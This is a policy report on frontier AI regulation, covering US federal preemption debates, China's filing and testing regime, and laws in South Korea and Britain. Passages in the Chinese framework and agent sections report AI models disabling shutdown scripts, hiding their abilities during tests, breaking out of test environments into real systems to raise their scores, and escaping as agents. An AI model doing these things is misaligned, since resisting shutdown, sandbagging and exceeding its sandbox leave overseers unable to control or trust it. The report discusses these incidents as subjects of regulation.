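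The framework would have let states enforce general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers, decide where companies build data centers, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. But the ban on states regulating AI development would have covered SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, and the framework offered no comparable federal duties to replace them.

On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under implied preemption, a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress never wrote that it should. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The commission can publish its interpretation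 of a statute, but courts do not have to accept it.

Colorado had already replaced the law in question, which dealt with automated decisions in areas such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it, and the governor signed a weaker version in May before any court ruled. The FTC's theory would be harder to use against SB 53, because its ban on false safety claims supports the commission's own work against deception.

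So far, pressure on states appears to have had more effect than legal argument. Neither Utah's bill nor Colorado's original act survived the year, although it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits influenced Colorado's decision. A state with a large legislature and a well-funded attorney general, such as California, has less reason to give way.

### From a three-year freeze to a floor

Congress, unlike the president, has the power to preempt state laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the idea had caused Rep. Lori Trahan significant trouble before the text came out.

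The dispute was mostly about how broadly to read those four words. Some commentators thought they covered only the three state frontier laws. Bullock thought a court would read them more broadly and consider what a law does in practice. He cited a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The ban formally applied only to sales, but the Court held that it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which states could not regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule on how chatbots talk to children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

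On that reading, the freeze would also have suspended a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It would have stopped new state laws in 2027, 2028 and most or all of 2029, which Bullock considers the larger loss. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, two trade groups, supported the draft, while the labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to its preemption, according to Hendrix.

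The sponsors defended the plan by saying that states would help enforce the federal standard. A fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compares the plan to the Clean Air Act. State attorneys general could receive companies' confidential filings and bring cases, so enforcement would not depend entirely on a willing federal administration. This would guard against federal neglect, but it would not let a state respond to a danger that the federal rules had missed.

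Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would not affect laws protecting minors, general laws or rules for companies that use AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, called it a targeted bill with uniform standards.

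The word "new" leaves it unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws. A lawyer for California could argue that SB 53 is not new and therefore stands. But the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets, and it mentions no expiry date. California's proposals for emergency shutdowns and limits on computing power seem to fall outside the three areas, so the state could probably still adopt them, but it could not broaden its definition of a reportable incident.

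The July text could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. Suppose Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, and Section 9(b) displaced existing state laws at once. California's duty to publish a safety framework would end that day, but the federal duty would not begin until March 1, 2028. For a year, no American law would require companies to have a framework. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticized Section 9(b) and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

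On November 19 Trahan changed the clause to a floor, so the federal bill would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect the public more. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three main federal proposals now overrides stronger state laws, a situation that would have been hard to imagine in June.

Courts would still have to decide whether a state law meets a federal floor. Suppose federal law required companies to report deaths within 24 hours, while a state gave them 72 hours but also required them to report escaped agents. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might strike down the state law, while one who compared them duty by duty would keep the state's requirement to report escapes and apply the federal deadline to deaths. Comparing duty by duty fits the purpose of a floor better, and the bill could require it.

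### The cost of many rulebooks

The main argument for a ceiling is that companies should not have to follow dozens of different laws. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned in March of "50 different state regulatory regimes." The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and found that 131 of them became law.

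CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. He reasoned that without state laws, businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast points out that the adoption and productivity figures are CCIA's own assumptions.

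The estimate covers state AI laws in general, most of which regulate things like hiring software and chatbots, so it is weak evidence about frontier laws in particular. A bank is unlikely to decide against using AI because Anthropic has to publish a safety framework in California. If Wagener's assumptions are right, they are a stronger argument for simplifying the rules for businesses that use AI than for cancelling SB 53.

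The direct cost to frontier developers depends on how many states act and how much their rules differ. If each extra state law cost a company $2 million a year in staff and lawyers, three laws would cost $6 million, or 1.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Fifty would cost $100 million, which is 20 percent of that company's revenue but 0.5 percent for a company with $20 billion. The present laws are a small burden because they are similar, but the objection would become serious if many states wrote their own audit standards.

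Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, made a more careful version of the case on December 1. He said that companies want one consistent standard and that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of online safety laws that require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so, which makes it hard to comply with both requirements. Nobody on the panel cited an equally direct conflict between two frontier AI laws.

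### What states have done, and what they cannot do

States acted while Congress did not, and federal drafters have copied from their laws. Bullock found that parts of the June draft repeated SB 53 almost word for word. At the December panel, Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" and said that three years is "a lifetime in AI." Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have little reason to worry about stricter state laws, and courts could settle any direct conflicts as usual.

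State laws also change what Congress must offer. In May, Obernolte offered mandatory transparency in return for a moratorium. After the Illinois House passed SB 315, Transformer judged that this deal would no longer work, because safety groups would expect a federal law to include audits too. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state laws, said advocates have more leverage when stronger laws are on the books.

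The best argument for federal law is capacity. Bullock, who opposed the June freeze, thinks only the federal government has the staff, technical resources and access to national security information to regulate frontier models well. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief and general framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois gave its officials no explicit power to write audit rules, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards for both frameworks and audits.

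That is a good reason to pass a federal law, but the law would not need a ceiling. If the federal rules were better, companies would follow them anyway and the state duties would add little. A ceiling matters most when the federal rules are weak, out of date or badly enforced, which is when the public would most need the state laws. Bullock's compromise would displace a state duty only where Congress creates a working federal version of it, which would remove most of the duplication at much less risk.

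### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on June 2, calling its approach "reverse federalism." States would develop the rules first, and Congress would then adopt the common parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 nationwide. The federal law would then displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks." States could still regulate areas such as youth protection and electricity.

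OpenAI could endorse SB 315 and still favor preemption because each state that copies other states' laws makes the eventual national standard more predictable.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's text, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

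The missed-deadline rule is the weakest part. It would treat a missed deadline as approval, so untested models could go on sale whenever CAISI fell behind. The institute suggests a limited extension instead. It also warns that Congress could write the preemption clause in a day, while the tests and auditors might take years to develop.

OpenAI has answers to some of these criticisms. Its blueprint treats the state requirements as a foundation to build on, and the compulsory test would go beyond anything the states require. OpenAI would not give CAISI a veto because it thinks safety should draw on several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper." It would also keep developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection for those that follow the rules. The institute accepts that avoiding a government censor is a legitimate aim, but points out that neither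 publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. That is a strong objection for the few models that CAISI had found dangerous.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's first proposal, published in June, was stricter. It was a framework modeled on aviation safety that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices, and many safety advocates saw the bill as a retreat from the framework.

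| | OpenAI blueprint (June) | Anthropic draft (October) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly compliance audit, plus technical assessments by organizations that CAISI certifies | Regular reviews by evaluators that register with the Commerce Department but need no license | Yearly compliance audit; for very large developers, a licensed verifier also judges whether safeguards are adequate |
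| Power to block a model | None | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary, who must justify the order if the developer contests it |
| Updating the rules | CAISI would develop tests and assessment standards | The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models | The Under Secretary for AI Security would write and revise minimum requirements |
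| State law | Displaces laws on the same frontier safety risks | Displaces laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Bars new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FRONTIER Act allows this too, but under Anthropic's draft evaluators would certify themselves, so a developer could more easily find a lenient one.

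The court procedure drew the angriest response. As Hashim describes it, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge could hardly ignore that harm, since the department would already have had to show a near-term risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, but adding one sentence to the draft would settle the point.

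Anthropic's draft would bar other federal agencies from acting. The July FRONTIER Act similarly makes the commerce secretary's emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. The larger difference is that Anthropic's draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also stop a state legislature or court from suspending a dangerous model. That would rule out the emergency shutdown power that California officials recommended in November.

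The draft would also be hard to strengthen later. It displaces state laws and gives no federal agency the power to update the standards, so only Congress could respond to a new danger. This is a worse flaw than the court procedure, especially in a proposal from a company whose leaders expect AI to advance very quickly.

Reactions to the draft varied. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad," while Bullock considered it fairly reasonable, though weaker than FRONTIER in important ways. He liked its rules on auditors' access to information. He also thought a company might sensibly limit emergency powers if it did not trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust after the export controls in June. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he thought Anthropic had put its own political safety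 first and was trying to get preemption passed in the last weeks of a Republican Congress.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a public post, which thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He made three main points about preemption. First, Anthropic has said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be narrow. Second, the draft let states keep their whistleblower laws, child protection laws and court-made liability rules. Third, some members of Congress will not vote for a bill that does nothing to limit state regulation, so a company that wants a law passed has to address their concerns.

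Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that Anthropic would rewrite part of the bill. Cimino said the new wording would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. That would answer two of the most serious objections, but it would not give federal officials any power to update the rules.

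Cimino's third point is politically realistic, but it was a stronger reason to compromise in September, before the elections gave Democrats control of both chambers and the leading House bill dropped its ceiling. A developer that still offers a ceiling is conceding more than the bill's sponsor is asking for.

### Lobbying and political money

Parts of the industry oppose the laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed. Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network and other trade groups opposed SB 315. CCIA opposed a broader AI bill in Connecticut, arguing that it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment." It objected at a hearing in March and asked the governor for a veto in a May letter, but he signed the bill.

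These groups disagree partly because they have different things to lose. The largest developers already write safety frameworks and can afford auditors. The Illinois law covers only the biggest developers, but an investment firm with stakes in many young companies may worry more about the rules that could follow. Trade groups also represent companies that use AI but do not train frontier models, and those companies would bear much of the cost of broader state laws.

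Companies have also spent heavily on elections. Butler, who opposes the industry on this issue, wrote in December 2025 that AI companies had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into political action committees (PACs) that year, but he gave no breakdown. The best-known committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigns for a single national approach to AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

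This spending helps explain why both sides expect to be heard, but it has not secured preemption. The Senate voted almost unanimously against preemption in 2025, and Democrats, most of whom oppose a ceiling, won the 2026 elections. Butler argues that companies able to spend this much do not need protection from state legislatures, because they can make their case in any state capital. The companies reply that making their case in all 50 capitals would still not give them a single set of rules.

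### Room for a deal

Democrats still need Republican votes, and Republicans most want preemption in return. In October, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote that there would be no compromise unless Sen. Maria Cantwell, who is due to chair the Commerce Committee, got "serious about preemption" of state frontier laws. According to Hashim and Irwin, Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, two of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its ceiling.

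Congress could in principle strike a narrow compromise by creating one national form for incident reports and model reports while leaving states free to require stricter audits or to stop a dangerous model. Differences between states in these reports add cost and little safety, and a single form would spare companies much of the paperwork they complain about. Republicans who want states out of AI development altogether would probably reject the compromise, and some safety groups would fear that any federal limit on state rules might later expand.

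None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. States are likely to move sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back to the Utah legislature in the coming session.

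## China's registration and security assessment

Since August 2023, China has required companies to go through an official review before they open a generative AI service to the public. No American law requires this. The review mainly covers the content a model generates. Chinese officials also worry about models' capabilities, but they have addressed those mostly through voluntary guidance.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services require registration and a security assessment for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. That phrase comes from older internet rules and covers nearly any chatbot open to the public. The requirement has no compute or revenue threshold, so a ten-person startup with a small model has the same duty as Alibaba.

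### From self-assessment to filing number

A developer with its own model goes through these steps:

1. It tests its training data and its model, or hires an outside assessor to do so, and writes a security assessment report.
2. It submits the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It also hands over its user agreement, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can then question the model themselves.
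3. It files the algorithm separately with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination "dual filing."
4. Once the service is live, it displays the model's name and filing number prominently, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains.

The process is easier for a company that builds on someone else's filed model. If a travel agency connects its app to a filed Alibaba model, for example, it only has to register the app with its local CAC office.

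The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review. Beijing officials said in February that they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Foreign companies must also file. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that Apple completed its filing for Apple Intelligence on July 8, and that official records for recent iPhones sold in mainland China now list filing numbers for Apple's service and two Alibaba models.

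By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The CAC accepted 497 services in those ten months, more than in all of 2025. These are counts of services, and one company can have several.

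### The tests and their pass marks

The tests come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that set the pass marks below. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that didn't follow it would have little to put in its assessment report.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
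|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent |

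The questions cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values," such as inciting subversion of state power or promoting terrorism, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are unfair business practices, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine.

A model can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions, but it can answer no more than 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. In the last test, the model may decline no more than 15 questions from a set that includes ordinary ones about China's political system, history and culture. This prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything political.

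TC260-003 tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these abilities. A model could therefore pass all its tests and still be able to break into a bank's network.

### Labels, penalties and incidents

Since September 1, 2025, companies have also had to label what their models produce. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a visible label, such as a watermark stating that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. A video platform can use the hidden label to identify a generated clip after someone has cropped out the watermark, unless they have also stripped the metadata.

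The CAC enforces these rules largely through campaigns. The first phase of this year's campaign dealt with more than 14,000 noncompliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to a July digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. In 2025 Shanghai officials summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a companion app whose characters had produced vulgar content.

Incident reporting follows the same priorities. Under a September 2025 guide for generative AI services, serious violations of core socialist values and large data leaks both count as major incidents. A provider should report them immediately if, for example, they happen five times in 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users. A separate CAC rule gives most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, compared with California's 15 days. However, that rule seems aimed at the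 operator of the affected network. If a Chinese AI agent broke into another company's servers, the victim would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to.

### What developers don't have to file

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, use it internally for a year, and never file anything. The exemption makes sense for a rule about public speech, since a model that only engineers use cannot sway public opinion, but it makes much less sense for preventing loss of control.

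The system also fits poorly with open-weight models, which many leading Chinese developers release. The Interim Measures regulate services, so a company that runs a downloaded model as a public chatbot has to file. It is much less clear that publishing the weights is a service.

A newer measure comes closer to controlling the models themselves. On October 16 the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and agents, to its list of restricted exports, according to Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. Companies had to start registering these exports immediately, while the ministry was still collecting comments. A spokesperson said the technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure and, in the wrong hands, could threaten humanity's common security. But the list excludes technology that is already open source, which is the easiest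 kind for criminals to get.

### Where catastrophic risk appears

Chinese policy documents discuss catastrophic risk more and more openly. The CAC's technical committee, TC260, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The first edition included a scenario in which a future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The second added a principle of preventing loss of control, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts.

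This year's edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes parts of that scenario as already happening. It cites models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of test environments and into real systems to raise their scores. The last closely matches OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, though the passage names no company. The preface also warns that AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction may escape human control. The framework calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risk and includes safety advice for model developers, but it carries no penalties.

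The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its AI article is too general to add much. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it does not require developers to test for any particular danger.

Rules for AI agents are more specific. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It calls on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and gives users the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore,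 told Reuters the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Mandatory standards have legal force in China, so this one could do more about loss of control than all three editions of the framework. How much more depends on whether it sets pass marks, as the content standard does.

In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, showing that the risk extends beyond American models. A few weeks later, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems.

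In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, also signed voluntary safety commitments organized by an industry alliance with government ties. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to maintain dedicated safety teams, and to be more open about their safety work. Like the White House Accord, the commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. Chinese law also has no equivalent of SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework, so a company that drops a promise about catastrophic risk does not break any rule written to enforce such promises.

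### A general law without a text

Officials have promised faster AI legislation several times this year. In May, a vice minister of justice listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, made a similar promise in July. In August, a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, which suggests the work is at an earlier stage.

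The planning agency gave more details on November 3. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of one of its departments, said China would set safety standards and ethics rules for an AI system's whole life cycle, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). If those standards covered training and internal use, they would close the biggest gap in the current system. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes," where they could test products under lighter rules, and agencies would regularly revise outdated provisions.

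The government has not published a draft of a general AI law or a date for one. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, an article from a Chinese intellectual property firm, describes the usual approach as regulating specific problems first and passing a national law "once the necessary conditions are in place." It also lists priorities for the next three to five years. Scholars have written model laws, which have no official status. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require permits for AI on a list of high-risk activities.

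Narrower drafts are moving faster. In late November the National Data Administration proposed that AI companies take reasonable measures against harmful output, such as content that endangers national security or infringes copyright. Companies could then cite those measures to reduce or avoid liability, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

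*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers take the key term to mean a looser "intelligence burst."

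The evidence supports Sheehan's reading of how far official language has moved. *Qiushi*'s website ran a shortened version on November 27 that kept the warning, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake. But the warning is one sentence in a long essay that gives more space to unequal access to AI and to foreign export controls. The essay calls for monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans that keep AI under human control, but not for slower development or tests before release. It suggests that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief.

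### Does China regulate AI?

A Chinese startup needs official clearance to release a chatbot that could be released in California without notifying anyone. Opponents of American rules sometimes argue that regulating AI would put the United States at a disadvantage because China does not regulate it, but that claim about China is false as a general statement.

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Chinese AI companies grew rapidly after Beijing regulated AI. This is good evidence that a review before launch does not have to cripple an industry. Companies might still have grown faster without the rules, though, and content rules may burden a developer more or less than tests for dangerous abilities would.

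The claim is much closer to the truth when limited to catastrophic risk. No Chinese law in force requires developers to test whether their models can help build a biological weapon, or to publish a plan for handling a model that can. California and the EU currently require more than China on these subjects.

### Is it the licensing proposed in Washington?

The other claim is that Chinese registration is the same as the licensing in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. China does license chatbots in the sense that a company submits its model, officials examine it, and the company can't launch the public service until they accept the filing. Chinese law calls this process a filing, not a permit, but the distinction matters little in practice.

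China does not license frontier models as such. It would review a small chatbot that discusses the news, but exempt a model that can attack power grids if the developer used it only internally. MONITOR would presumably not review the chatbot, and would review the second model only before a release.

CAC officials look for political and social content that the state prohibits, while MONITOR's reviewers would look for dangerous abilities. The Chinese system is a clear example of the political control that American critics of licensing fear. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting reviewers to listed abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and forbidding them to consider the opinions in a model's output.

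## Rules and plans in seven other countries

Of the seven countries covered here, only South Korea has a law in force that places special duties on developers of very large models. Britain and Australia rely on voluntary testing, although Australia announced in November that it would legislate. Japan and India have chosen light or voluntary rules. Canada's main AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil has not yet finished its bill.

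| Country | What binds a frontier developer now | What is under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, with most fines on hold until at least January 2027 | Amendments to the act; a separate law on defense and security AI |
| United Kingdom | General laws on data, competition and online safety | Incident reporting through a cybersecurity bill; a committee wants a full AI safety bill |
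| Australia | General laws; the national AI safety standard is voluntary | Six mandatory duties and a new regulator, with a bill due in 2027 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, which has no fines | Further plans and guidelines under the act |
| India | General laws on online content and personal data | Voluntary guidelines, with new law only if gaps appear |
| Canada | General laws; a voluntary code for generative AI | An international Technology Stability Board |
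| Brazil | General laws on data and consumer protection | Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 |

### South Korea's threshold and its small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Frontier models fall under the last of these. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, the same as California's. Of the two models in the earlier compute example, only the larger, at 1.8×10^26 operations, would exceed it.

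A developer above the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on this to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The public is likely to learn less from these reports than from the frameworks companies publish in California, because the reports go to the ministry.

Large foreign companies must also have a representative in South Korea for officials to deal with. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* names the two best-known companies affected. The duty applies to companies with at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in yearly revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in South Korea. The US International Trade Administration adds that a smaller company may need one if it has paid a fine for ignoring an official order.

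The fines are small for a frontier developer. The maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 30 seconds. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a representative, and defying an order to stop or correct a violation. Poor risk management is not one of them, so the ministry could fine a developer for it only if the developer refused an order to improve.

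Even these fines are mostly on hold. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* set a deadline of December 22, 2025 for public comments. Two days later, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but would suspend fines for a time. The grace period lasts at least a year, and officials may extend it. During that time, they will generally open investigations only in cases of serious social harm, such as a death. A developer therefore must comply now but has little reason to expect a penalty before January 22, 2027.

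The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected that the compute threshold in South Korea's AI act is too blunt. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) also complained that the law makes companies report on their procedures when they should be judged on how their systems perform. The second criticism is reasonable, since a developer can write a good risk plan for a dangerous model. But judging performance requires reliable tests, and there are no agreed tests for loss of control.

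Other critics think the act leaves too much out. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) covers a November 16 discussion that included Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee. The act was criticized there for not making clear which company in a supply chain has which duty, and for lacking procedures to assign blame and compensate victims when an AI agent causes an accident. This seems the more urgent problem, given that AI agents have escaped over the past year.

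The government plans to fix such gaps by amending existing laws. On November 6 the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should revise the AI Basic Act and other current laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Defense and security, which the act excludes, will get separate legislation.

The amendments are unlikely to limit development. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that South Korea "cannot afford" one. Bae argued in The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) that a leader adjusting its pace is in a different position from a country still catching up, though he also wanted safety work to keep up with the technology.

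### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it has not introduced a bill to create them. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* finds no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, either.

The bill has been delayed for several reasons. A fight over whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work took up much of Parliament's time for technology in 2025, and ministers then put the bill off to prepare a broader one. The government also wants AI investment and has presented its lighter approach as an advantage over the EU's. And it gets early access to frontier models through the AI Security Institute without a law.

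The institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before release. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan believes no other country outside the United States has access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. The institute can study these models, tell developers what it finds and publish research, but it cannot demand access to a model, order a developer to fix one, or delay a release.

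The institute's access also depends on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. By October 12 the institute was testing them again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law requiring access would not have fully prevented the interruption, because an American company cannot ignore its own government. But it would have forced the company to choose between obeying the US government and selling the model in Britain, which would have given both governments a reason to settle the matter quickly.

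In the same October speech, Narayan announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The amendments would deal with loss of control and with reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

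Polo also warned that the reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who are the likely victims. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report what it could see from its own side. An amendment that left out developers would miss the most useful evidence, because the developer's logs would record what the agent had done and where else it had been.

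A committee of MPs wants much more. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarizes the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, which found ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Among other gaps, there is no legal power to obtain models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, and no way to stop unsafe development. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges whether its own models meet it.

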